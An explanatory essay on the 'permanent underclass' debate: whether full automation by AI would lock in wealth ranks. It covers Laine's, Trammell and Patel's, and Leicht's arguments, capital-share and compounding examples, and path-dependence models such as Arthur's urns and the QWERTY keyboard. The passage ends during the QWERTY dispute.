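# Will the next few years fix who gains from AI? The arguments over a closing window for wealth and careers

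## What is said to be closing, and for whom

In writing about AI, the "permanent underclass" means the people who would have no way to rise once machines can do every job. The argument is that people have a few years left to build wealth before AI does their work better and more cheaply than they can. After that, wages would disappear and everyone would stay in their current position, with the wealthy using machines to grow richer and the rest living on welfare. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, a rebuttal, quotes the best-known version, from a *New York Times* essay by the journalist Jasmine Sun: "we will get frozen in our current class positions".

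Most people who repeat the claim are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all paid work, though usage varies. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, include robots that can do physical work. In the popular version, as Borretti tells it in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, all white-collar work disappears within a few years. The difference affects the deadline, because a plumber could keep earning for some time after an accountant no longer could.

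### An old word and a new fear

The term "underclass" long predates the worry about AI. michael-dean-k's *Notes on the permanent underclass* traces it to the economist Gunnar Myrdal's 1963 book *Challenge to Affluence* and to fears at the time that automation would destroy common jobs. By 1989, American writers on social policy had given it a harsher meaning. According to City Journal, Isabel Sawhill's introduction to a magazine issue on the subject listed violent crime, drug abuse, teenage pregnancy, illiteracy and joblessness among the hallmarks of the underclass. In both senses, the word described a minority at the bottom of an economy that still had plenty of work for others. People in the AI industry now apply it to almost anyone who depends on wages, including themselves.

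At the end of December 2024, Laine (2024) published an influential early statement of the new idea, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Laine disagreed with people who said that money would stop mattering, and argued that AI able to replace workers would let money buy results more easily than ever while stripping most people of their bargaining power. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied at length in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Over the following year, people reduced the argument to a slogan, "X years to escape the permanent underclass", and the *New Yorker* ran an article about it in 2025. Alexander returned to the subject on his blog in January 2026 with *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He named Laine's essay and a later one by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel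 among the slogan's sources. He also noticed that the people repeating it were well-off people in Silicon Valley and hardly ever poor people.

Sun's essay, *The A.I. Fear Keeping Silicon Valley Up at Night*, followed on 30 April 2026, according to New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026). Sun writes in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that she spent two and a half months on it and interviewed more than fifty researchers, economists and policy people. She opened the essay by saying that most people she knows in the AI industry think "the median person is screwed", but she also reported that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme scenario.

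It is hard to say how many people believe it. In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex (Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*), Sun called the phrase in many ways "a meme and a hyperbole" and doubted that most of Silicon Valley sincerely holds the belief. But she took it seriously that the vast majority of the AI people she knew expected the technology to raise inequality and make it harder to move up, and that workers in their twenties were choosing jobs on the basis of the joke. Her evidence comes from conversations, many of them off the record, with people she meets in and around San Francisco. These are good evidence of the mood there, but they don't show that the forecast is right. Sun suspects that the industry generalises too freely from programming, which has two advantages that most jobs lack: training data is plentiful, and a computer can check whether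 the code runs.

The worry has since spread. In September 2026 the inequality economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman took up the wider theme in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, an essay for the magazine *Noema* (Milanović, 2026). Cameron, in *Why Gen Z's wealth-building future could be threatened by AI*, reports a survey by the pension provider TIAA in which 40 percent of respondents, and 51 percent of the youngest adults, called AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans. This worry is far milder than the fear of a permanent caste system, but it comes from a much broader public than Sun's.

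### Three chances under one slogan

The "closing window" can mean the chance to own a share of AI, the chance to get a job and learn from it, or the chance to influence how people build and govern the technology. These chances could end at different times and for different reasons.

The chance to own assets is what people most often say is closing. Most people buy assets out of wages, so if wages stop, a household will have to rely on roughly what it already owns. Trammell and Ho argue that people who reach AGI with little savings could not support themselves afterwards. A narrower version of the argument circulates in San Francisco. Sun told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people in AI encourage one another to believe that only literal equity in frontier AI will give them economic leverage later. (Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and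 OpenAI and Anthropic are among the few companies that build them.) Anybody with an index fund already has a stake under the broader version, but hardly anybody has the equity that the narrower one requires, and Anthropic's share listing bears on how far that will change.

The chance to get hired may close much earlier. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that includes a revised version of Laine's piece, describes "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring beginners, then lay people off in waves that move up the hierarchy. In Sun's example of why beginners would go first, an image generator helps a senior designer sketch early ideas for a brand, but the junior who used to illustrate the company blog loses that work because the blog's editors can now generate the images themselves. Some people define the underclass by this window alone. *硅谷知名风投A16z合伙人* (2026), from the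 Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the term as those who did not get into a leading AI lab, or did not use the latest tools to advance their careers, and so may stay behind for good. Piper (2026), in *Can you tinker your way out of the permanent underclass?*, describes early adopters' hope that familiarity with the tools will keep them out of the underclass.

If beginners can no longer enter a trade, that does not by itself fix anyone's economic rank. As long as employers pay for some kind of human work, a person shut out of one trade can in principle rise in another, though they may lose a great deal in the move. The claim that ranks will become permanent requires the stronger premise that employers will no longer pay for any human work.

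People talk least about the chance to gain influence. Laine thought citizens should secure good treatment from their governments while those governments still need their work. Alexander holds that if these are the last years to grow rich, they are also the last years to have a lasting influence, which is worth more than wealth. Sun adds that a few individuals might matter so much now because so few people build frontier models that their personal convictions can settle large decisions.

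A researcher at a leading lab has shares, a job and a say, which is probably why people in San Francisco blur the three chances together. For a nurse with a pension fund and a vote, they are separate. The chances can also conflict. Sun told 80,000 Hours that about half of a friend's doctoral cohort at Berkeley had decided to finish early for jobs at AI labs, and that some independent writers and policy advocates had also moved to the labs. Some of them may gain influence inside, but each move leaves fewer informed people who can criticise the labs from outside.

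### Who would be stuck

Most of the dispute is about what economists call lock-in, a state in which ranks or shares barely change any more, whatever people later do. Path dependence, which is common in economies, means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. Laine imagines a future in which a person matters because "my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI". If the uncle's job decided the family's standing, that is path dependence. It becomes lock-in only if nobody can change that standing afterwards.

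In the popular version, the people who get stuck are individuals, chiefly workers without savings. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, focuses on families. He argues that without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the transition or their heirs, and within that group to those who save most. Alexander suggests that the sharpest divide might be between generations, since people alive today could earn compound returns for centuries before people born in the far future receive their first payment.

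Others doubt that anyone would be safe at the top. Borretti argues that if machines really did everything better, neither property nor shares in OpenAI would protect any human being, billionaires included. The Chinese commentary account 格隆 reaches a similar conclusion about today's elites (格隆 (2026), in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念*). It argues that AI is weakening their control of information, sales channels and large organisations, on which their power rests, much as industrial war undid Europe's aristocracy. If either is right, winning a place among the owners would not bring lasting security.

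Laine expects upstarts to stop beating large firms, because a rich incumbent could buy superhuman labour in any field. Trammell expects poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average, by importing equipment and techniques that made their underused workers more productive. That route would disappear under full automation, when machines can do every job, including starting and running companies. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

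None of these claims implies the others. The leading AI companies could change every five years while the same families stayed rich, if they held diversified investments. A company could also keep its lead for decades in a country that taxed its profits and distributed the revenue widely.

### Growing richer in the same place

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating the fear of a low income and the fear of being stuck at one economic rank as the same. A medical student has a low income but a good chance of moving up. In a fully automated economy, someone with a middling fortune might have a very high income and still be unable to change rank.

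Laine defines labour as human mental and physical effort that produces something of value. Capital is the factories, data centres, software and other things people have built for use in production, and the money that can pay for them. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers. Trammell says the capital share in developed countries has historically been between 20 and 40 percent. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

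Income inequality depends on the capital share because Americans' earnings are less unequal than their wealth. Today most income comes from work. If the capital share rose to 1, all income would come from wealth, and the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 even if everybody held the same mix of assets.

Suppose work no longer pays and three households live off what they own. Machines are so productive that capital returns 30 percent a year (an invented figure). Each household spends a third of its return and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows by 20 percent a year.

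| Household | Wealth at the start | Yearly spending at the start | Wealth after 20 years | Yearly spending after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 | $3.8 million | $383,000 |
| B | $1 million | $100,000 | $38 million | $3.8 million |
| C | $100 million | $10 million | $3.8 billion | $383 million |

Household A began poor and ends up spending 38 times as much as before. But it still owns about 0.1% of the total, and the Gini coefficient for the three households has stayed at 0.66. Their ranking has not changed either. A basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, could have spared A its early poverty without changing that ranking.

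The freeze depends on the assumptions. For inequality to settle at a high level, Trammell says, everyone must face the same tax rate, save at the same rate, earn the same return and suffer no shocks to their wealth. In the essay's illustration, the Gini coefficient for income settles at 0.95, compared with a highest recorded national figure of 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If one assumption doesn't hold, people's places can change. If A reinvested five sixths of its return while the others carried on as before, it would overtake B after about 56 years and C after about 169, both longer than a working life. If the rich save more or earn better returns, as Trammell expects, the gaps widen instead.

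Laine's own fear is mainly of a static society in which ambitious people cannot rise in status. If AI is strong enough, Laine does not expect material want to be the main problem. The software writer swyx accepts that gaps will widen and objects only to the word "permanent". City Journal rejects the premise of mass unemployment, arguing that human wants are endless and that workers replaced by machines in one task will find others.

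### Where the disagreement lies

Some people conclude that anyone who can should build wealth now, while human work still earns it. Others expect today's leading AI companies to stay ahead, which would make an early job at one, or an early stake in it, especially valuable. A third group expects those companies to lose their lead, citing earlier technologies whose pioneers lost out. Alexander and those who agree with him would use these years to gain influence rather than wealth.

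Evidence can narrow much of this disagreement. If people can still earn a living from work, there is no deadline, whatever happens to inequality. If work stops paying but fortunes made now are taxed away or lost, people gain little by meeting the deadline. How much a person's choice of shares matters depends on whether the leading companies keep their lead, and a worker's benefit from starting early depends on whether skills learned on today's tools stay useful as the tools change.

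The length of the supposed window depends on timelines, the field's word for estimates of when AI will transform the world. People who repeat the slogan often say two or three years, according to michael-dean-k. Trammell makes no claim about dates. AI progress is quick. The independent evaluator METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate doesn't measure how much of an ordinary job consists of such tasks.

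## The case for building wealth before human labour loses its value

Laine's essay of December 2024 starts from the point that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. A rich person can easily buy a factory or a data centre, but hiring the people who would make the best use of it is harder. It takes talent to recognise talent, so outsiders to a field often pick badly, and the best people are rare and tend to care more about a discipline or a mission than about pay. Laine's main example is rockets. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded Blue Origin in 2000, two years before SpaceX started, but SpaceX still left it far behind. One reader objected that SpaceX had never been the poorer of the two, which weakens the example. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley's well-funded aeroplane project, are a better one.

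AI that could replace workers would remove these obstacles. Once an AI had proved to be a great researcher, anyone with enough computing power could run another copy, so buyers would no longer compete to hire one person. Competition among the copies would lower the price. The AI would also have no vocation of its own, so nobody would have to persuade it to take the work. An investor could then get results simply by spending money. Laine suggests that a venture capital fund might launch hundreds of companies run entirely by AI, without having to find human founders.

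The same change would be a disaster for people without money. Outsiders have risen in the past through routes such as business, science, political ideas and elected office, and Laine expects full automation to narrow all of them. He thinks politics would suffer least, because voters probably want a human for the job and politicians write the rules. He grants that AI is making it easier to start a company for now, since a small team can do much more. On this view, the last years before full automation are unusually good for ambitious people, which is much of why the argument feels so urgent to those who accept it.

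### Why states might stop caring

The same loss of leverage makes Laine worry about governments. States have come to treat their people better over the past few centuries, partly because moral ideas changed and partly because societies grew richer, but he also gives a lot of weight to self-interest. An industrial state that wanted to keep up with its rivals needed educated workers and had to worry about strikes and mutinies. If machines ran the economy and the army, rulers would no longer have these reasons to treat people well. Only about 13 percent of the world's people live in liberal democracies, so most people would depend on the goodwill of rulers they can't vote out.

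*The Intelligence Curse*, which Laine wrote with Luke Drago in 2025, gives this problem its name. The analogy is to the "resource curse", the tendency of states with plenty of oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Such a state gains little by building schools, because its revenue comes from those resources and doesn't depend on what educated people earn. Drago and Laine argue that AGI would put every government and large company in a similar position, because their revenue would come from machines and they would have no financial reason to invest in ordinary people.

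Oil states have varied a great deal, though. Autocrats ruled both Oman and Equatorial Guinea, and each country took in a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The incentive that Drago and Laine describe is real, but it evidently leaves rulers a lot of room to behave well or badly. Drago and Laine themselves reject the idea that the outcome is inevitable. They propose building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, spreading control of AI widely, and strengthening democratic institutions while citizens still have bargaining power.

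### What Laine wanted readers to do

About a year after the essay appeared, Laine complained that people kept misreading it. Most of the discussion had been about whether to save money before AGI and how much inequality between people matters. He had meant to write about power, whether ambitious people could still change the world, and whether societies would stagnate if nobody could challenge those at the top. He said he had not wanted readers to build up capital at AI labs or trading firms. He had warned against this near the end of the essay, although he also conceded there that his argument raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years. He now thinks a title with less emphasis on capital might have helped.

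Laine's own numbers suggest that fear of poverty is a weak reason to save. He calculates that if the wealth of America's billionaires doubled 16 times, 1 percent of it would be enough to give every person on Earth $500,000. If the economy doubled every few months, as some people expect after AGI, those 16 doublings would take less than a decade. Several readers replied that in such a world a tiny amount of savings, or none, would be enough for a comfortable life. One added that doubling a vast fortune would make little difference, since a person could do almost as much with half a planet as with a whole one.

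The case for building wealth before labour loses its value depends on what people want the money for. It is strong for anyone who cares about status, wants influence over the future, or has goals that more money would always help, such as a very long life or large-scale philanthropy. For someone who only wants to be comfortable, wealth is insurance in case governments and billionaires don't share the gains from AI.

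### Why saving by the rich has corrected itself

Laine explains why wealth would matter more but says less about how fortunes would grow relative to one another. Trammell and Patel address that question in "Capital in the 22nd Century", published in December 2025. They were responding to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. In Piketty's account, the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn better returns on it, so their wealth keeps growing faster than everyone else's. Trammell and Patel think this account is wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

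They argue that he was wrong about the past because capital has needed workers. A person has two hands, so a third hammer is less useful than the first two. When the rich build more equipment than workers can easily use, each piece earns less, and each hour of work becomes more valuable because employers need people to run the extra equipment. Interest rates fall and wages rise. Trammell also compares the rich to people who own all the oases in a desert. An owner who digs a new well earns more. But if every owner digs until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water collapses, so the owners together earn less than when they started and the people who drink the water benefit.

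Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily capital replaces labour. Economists usually write it as σ. If capital per worker grows by a factor of m and technology stays the same, the standard formula is:

new capital share ÷ new labour share = (old capital share ÷ old labour share) × m^((σ − 1)/σ)

If the capital share is one third, owners receive one dollar for every two that go to workers, a ratio of 0.5. If each worker then has ten times as much capital, the result depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth of its original value, 0.05, and the capital share falls to 0.05 divided by 1.05, or about 5 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, about 3.16. It rises to 1.58, and the capital share rises to about 61 percent.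 The last two columns below follow from the same model with a fixed number of workers.

| Elasticity | Capital share after a tenfold rise in capital | Owners' total income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | falls by 80% | 2.0 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 2 | 61% | 5.4 times as high | 1.7 times as high |

In the first row, the owners are in the same position as the oasis owners, with ten times the capital and a fifth of the income. In the last row, their saving pays off well, and a further tenfold rise in capital would bring their share to 83 percent. Wages rise in every row, so workers can lose a large part of their share of the economy and still earn more than before.

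The capital share has never fallen to 5 percent, because technology has kept improving. Inventors mostly find ways to save labour, so each worker can handle more equipment than the last generation could. Trammell compares capital and labour to left and right shoes, which people buy together, so spending on one stays in proportion to spending on the other. This is why the capital share has moved within a fairly narrow range. Most economists agree with Trammell, and not Piketty, that the elasticity is below 1.

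### What full automation would change

A robot that can do a worker's job doesn't need a person to operate it. Suppose a country has 100 million workers, each robot does as much as one worker, and production needs nothing else. With 100 million robots, their owners receive half of all income. With 900 million they receive 90 percent, and with 9.9 billion they receive 99 percent. Owners can keep adding robots without creating the glut of idle machines that used to hurt them. The summary of a March 2026 interview with Trammell from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes this as capital and labour becoming "gross substitutes", meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1.

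The argument depends on automation being complete enough. If people still had to do some essential part of the work, they would be the scarce input, and the labour share might even rise. Trammell accepts this, and in January 2026 he and Patel added a note defining full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make every product or something close to it. People might still work in such an economy, and their wages might be very high, but they would earn a tiny fraction of total income. This is a weaker condition than the popular slogan's, which assumes that wages disappear.

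Trammell has since stated the conclusion a little more cautiously. In June 2026 he said on Patel's podcast that even complete automation of most supply chains could raise or lower the capital share, because people might tire of machine-made goods and spend their money on things only a human can provide. He still expected the capital share to rise. He argued that some people never seem satisfied with how much capital they have, and that because they save the most, they would eventually own most of the wealth and decide what the economy produces.

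### Equal returns and unequal ones

Once work stops paying, if everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same returns, each person's share of wealth stays fixed, as with households A, B and C. Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, explained that Laine's argument implies equal returns because everyone would have AI investment advisers of about the same quality, so nobody could get ahead by investing more cleverly.

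Trammell and Patel think even this is optimistic, because small differences in returns compound. If two families start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, but one earns 12 percent a year and the other 10 percent, the first will be twice as rich as the second after about 38 years. If machines made capital five times as productive and the returns were 60 and 50 percent, it would take about 11 years.

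The speed-up depends on the gap between the two families' returns widening as returns rise. If the richer family earned 52 percent a year and the other earned 50, the richer one would need more than 50 years to pull ahead by a factor of two, longer than in the slow economy. Rapid growth alone therefore doesn't make fortunes diverge faster. The outcome depends largely on why the rich earn better returns and whether that would continue.

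Large fortunes earn higher returns partly because they can more easily afford good advice. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, and argued that big funds can afford better managers and have a wider choice of investments. AI advisers might remove some of this advantage, but Trammell expects the best advice still to cost money, and that cost is a smaller share of a large fortune. He thinks access to investments that small savers cannot buy matters more.

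### Who can buy the assets that will matter

Much of each year's economic growth comes from young companies that expand quickly, often by taking customers from older ones. These companies are usually private while they grow, so the gains go to founders, early employees and large investors. According to Trammell, private companies held 8 percent of American non-financial corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in ideas and software, which outsiders find hard to judge and which would lose some of their value if the company published the details. Large investors can pay for a close inspection, but small investors cannot, so they offer less for the shares.

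He adds that in an extremely unequal world, companies would have even less reason to sell shares to the public, because the public would have so little money to invest. The sultan of Oman was able to buy a stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when an American with an ordinary workplace pension could not.

Events have partly weakened this argument. In November 2026 Anthropic completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, or about $94 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, explains that ordinary investors can now buy into the company directly and that index funds and workplace pensions should give many more Americans a small stake over time. Trammell had already softened his view in June, when he told Patel that well under 20 percent of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, is private. He said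 that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably list before long, and that he expected owning a slice of everything to keep getting easier.

But the listing also fits the essay's point about young companies. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, six months before the public could buy shares. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, about a third above what buyers in the offering had paid. A pension saver who invests now can share in any future growth, but has missed the growth that turned a start-up into one of the world's most valuable companies.

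Most Americans own little of any company, listed or not. Trammell gives these figures for shares in listed companies in 2023:

| Group of American households, by wealth | Part of all household-owned shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares at all. The poorest half keep about half their wealth in property, usually the home they live in. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house one of the worst assets to hold through a large advance in automation, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and the very rich will not compete to buy it. Owning a house also doesn't mean owning much land. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If they are right, the future would be less equal than the present distribution of wealth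 suggests, since the assets of the poor would grow more slowly than those of the rich.

### The end of new founders and the weight of inheritance

When a start-up succeeds, its founders and first employees keep a large part of the shares, so some of the biggest new fortunes go to people who were not rich before. This is a major source of wealth churn, the replacement of old fortunes by new ones. Trammell expects full automation to end it, because the entrepreneur would then be a machine that somebody already owns, and its profits would go to that owner or the owner's heirs.

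Wages also let each generation build up capital mostly from its own work, since people today save part of their pay when young and live on the savings in old age. Without significant wages, the young would own only what somebody gave them. How rich a child became would depend on how much its parents had per child and how much of that they passed on. What parents teach their children, which now greatly affects the children's earnings, would hardly matter. If people also lived longer, they might be poor for most of their lives and then inherit an enormous sum in old age, unless their parents gave money away early.

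Family fortunes have often ended because somebody spent them. In the economy that Trammell and Patel describe, one reckless heir could ruin a family for good, because nobody could earn the money back. They expect rich families to respond by limiting what heirs can spend, for instance with trusts that pay out slowly. Foundations could also keep growing. American law makes them spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but that would barely slow their growth if capital returned many times that. All this assumes that the law continues to protect such arrangements and that governments don't tax the wealth away.

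### Why poor countries might stop catching up

Under this forecast, poor countries would stop catching up because they would lose their main advantage, a large supply of underused workers. Trammell points out that robots can work anywhere, so investors would no longer have a reason to build where those workers live.

Oil, minerals and sunshine would help a few places. American companies already build data centres in the Gulf for its energy rather than its workers. But natural resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income. Even if poor countries owned all of them, that would not close the gap for a long time. Foreigners also own a large part of what poor countries have, about half in South Africa.

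Even under this forecast, a country that saved more than the others would gain on them. Suppose capital returns 30 percent a year everywhere. A poor country that reinvests 40 percent of its return grows by 12 percent a year, and a rich one that reinvests 20 percent grows by 6 percent. If the rich country started out twenty times richer, the poor one would catch up in about 54 years. But it would have to consume a smaller share of its income than rich countries for two generations, without the help that cheap labour gave South Korea or China.

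In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Leicht reaches a similar forecast through a different argument. He accepts the premises of the permanent underclass and argues that the people who worry about it most are among the best protected. Americans can vote for a government that can tax or restrain the AI companies. The other 193 countries have no frontier developer to tax or regulate, but foreign firms with better AI would still undercut their exporters, and criminals would use it everywhere.

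Leicht's argument depends mainly on access to the models. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group in April 2026, the first list of users included no company or government outside the United States. By late May, he says, a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. Such a delay may not hurt a firm that only wants a competent assistant, but in cyberattacks or financial trading, where one side's AI competes directly with the other's, a good model can still lose every time to a better one. He expects copying the leaders to get harder as computing costs rise, though people in the industry disagree about this.

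Countries on the periphery would not be poor by present standards. Their people would keep getting richer and healthier at roughly the pace of the past two centuries, while the centre grew much faster. Earnings from exports such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits would buy an ever smaller share of the world economy, and the exporting countries' governments would lose their say in world affairs. Leicht thinks rich countries without frontier AI are likely to make this worse by shutting out American systems in favour of weaker local ones. He thinks they should instead offer sites and electricity for American data centres in exchange for access, and defend whatever the AI economy cannot do without, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips.

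Trammell told Patel that poorer countries should start investing in companies around the world now, through a national fund or by helping citizens to buy shares, because even modest savings could grow substantially if returns became very high. He thought they should also keep training workers, since AGI might take a long time to arrive. Imas, the University of Chicago economist who joined the interview and now directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, added that broad funds would work only if the gains from AI spread through the economy as electricity's did. If a few companies kept the gains, a country would have to own those companies.

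### The advice to anyone who wants a large share

Trammell and Patel's advice is only for people who care about their place in the future distribution of wealth, whether for themselves, their heirs or a cause. They advise anyone not already among the richest to start accumulating capital as early as possible, and to try to join or found the private companies that own valuable AI technology. They also advise these people to prefer assets that can be moved, in case a tax or some other shock hits the country where they are held, and to take unusually large risks. Trammell calls this gamble "your only hope of catching up," though he admits it will probably ruin those who take it.

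The advice for those who reach the top is almost the reverse. They should save nearly everything, avoid going bust, and bind themselves and their heirs to the plan. To decide how much risk to take, they should follow something close to the Kelly rule, which picks the bets that maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. For a gambler who wins an even-money bet 60 percent of the time, the rule is to stake a fifth of their money each round, and their wealth then typically grows by about 2 percent a round. Staking half typically shrinks it by about 3 percent a round. Staking everything gives the highest average result but leaves only about one gambler in 27,000 with any money after 20 rounds. Over a very long time, if saving and investment opportunities are equal, nearly all wealth ends up with people who invest roughly as the rule prescribes.

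This is why the two sets of advice differ. A patient investor who starts with little and follows the rule will keep a tiny share of wealth for ever, because the rich can follow it too. Only a gamble could change that. The advice to gamble therefore makes sense for someone who would prefer a small chance of a great fortune to a secure modest one, but it is terrible for almost anyone else.

### Where the deadline comes from

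This argument does not include a date, and Trammell and Patel decline to give one. It supports the claim "you have three years" only if one also assumes that full automation is about three years away.

They say full automation is probably coming soon if forecasters and AI developers are right, but the survey they cite suggests a much later date. It asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do all human work. The combined answers gave a 25 percent chance by 2058 and a median date just after 2100. The survey is poor evidence of what experts think now, because it dates from 2023, before most of the progress that worries people in San Francisco. *The Intelligence Curse* sees a real chance of AGI within a few years of 2025. Even AGI would not automatically bring full automation in Trammell's sense, which also requires enough robots, chips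 and power stations to make capital abundant.

How people should respond to this argument depends on when human labour loses its value. Before any returns, somebody who saves $20,000 a year will have $100,000 after five years and $1.5 million after 75. If only five years remain, ordinary saving will hardly change a person's wealth rank, and only a gamble could. If a working life remains, people can still build wealth by earning, saving and investing, and someone who had staked everything on a risky start-up at 25 would probably have lost the money for nothing.

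The window could also close gradually. If full automation had arrived and the world's capital grew by 50 percent a year while some people still earned steady wages, a year's savings would buy a share of that capital a third smaller than the year before. After ten years, the share would be less than 2 percent of what it once was. In this model, the chance to rise through work fades when wages stop keeping pace with capital. That could begin well before the last job disappears, or never happen if people kept paying enough for human work.

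## The case that today's AI leaders will stay ahead

Trammell and Patel's advice to join or found a company that owns valuable AI technology is worth far more if today's leading companies are still ahead when human labour loses its value. Rivals can see what worked and copy it, but a head start lasts when being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that a product or company becomes more attractive, or cheaper to run, as more people use it.

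### How a small lead can become permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of this process in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published a version in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. A century earlier, Alfred Marshall had seen that one firm would win a market with increasing returns, but he could say only that the winner would be whichever firm got a good start, and Arthur wanted to know how the start decides the outcome.

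In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose one at a time, in random order, and keep what they chose. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone finds a technology more useful when more people have already adopted it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A's fans value A at 10 and B at 7, B's fans feel the reverse, and each earlier user adds 1 to a technology's value. At first people pick their favourite, so the lead shifts back and forth at random. But once B is four users ahead, even A's fans get more from B, since 7 plus 4 is more than 10. From then on everyone chooses B, and its lead keeps growing.

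With these numbers, the market locks in after 16 choices on average. A technology that gets two users ahead has a 75 percent chance of taking the whole market, even though it is no better than the other. Somebody who knew everyone's tastes could predict that one technology would win, but not which. A small tax or subsidy could change the result early on, but not later.

Arthur did not think every market works like this. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads because the good dam sites run out, and such technologies tend to share a market. Two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of wider use level off before either gets far enough ahead.

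An urn model shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, each standing for a customer of one of two companies. Each draw takes a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The first draw raises the drawn colour's share from 50 to 67 percent, while the thousandth can change the shares by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the early draws largely decide where the shares settle. If red leads by nine balls to three after ten draws, blue has only about a 3 percent chance of ending up with the majority.

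If the odds instead depend on the square of each company's customer count, red's chance of winning the next customer at nine to three rises from 75 to 90 percent, and there is about a 35 percent chance that blue never wins another. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, studied a wide class of such urns, in which the odds can differ from the current shares.

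| What the odds depend on | Leader's chance of the next customer at 9 to 3 | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of customer numbers | 63% | Shares drift back to equal |
| Customer numbers | 75% | Shares settle where the early draws left them, more or less |
| Square of customer numbers | 90% | One company takes almost everything |

A company with three quarters of the customers has to win more than three quarters of the new ones to increase its share, so being big or winning a simple majority of new customers isn't enough.

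### The argument over the typewriter keyboard

The economic historian Paul David gave the theory its most famous example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867 and spent the next six years improving it. The metal bars that carried the letters kept jamming when a typist struck keys quickly, so he rearranged the keys to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington took on the machine in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s there were still only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Competitors were by then bringing out designs that avoided the jamming problem, and one rival keyboard had a main row of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. The industry was nevertheless settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

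David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Because a typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its keys, employers had a reason to buy the keyboard most typists had learned, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. Typists found it hard to relearn, while manufacturers could change their layouts cheaply, so manufacturers adopted the layout that typists already knew. David thought the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the Dvorak layout, patented in 1932, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

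The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis rejected this. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they argued that economists used one term for very different situations. Some path dependence is harmless. A person who parts their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing. Sometimes a choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. Path dependence is a market failure only when people could have known about and reached a better option but didn't.

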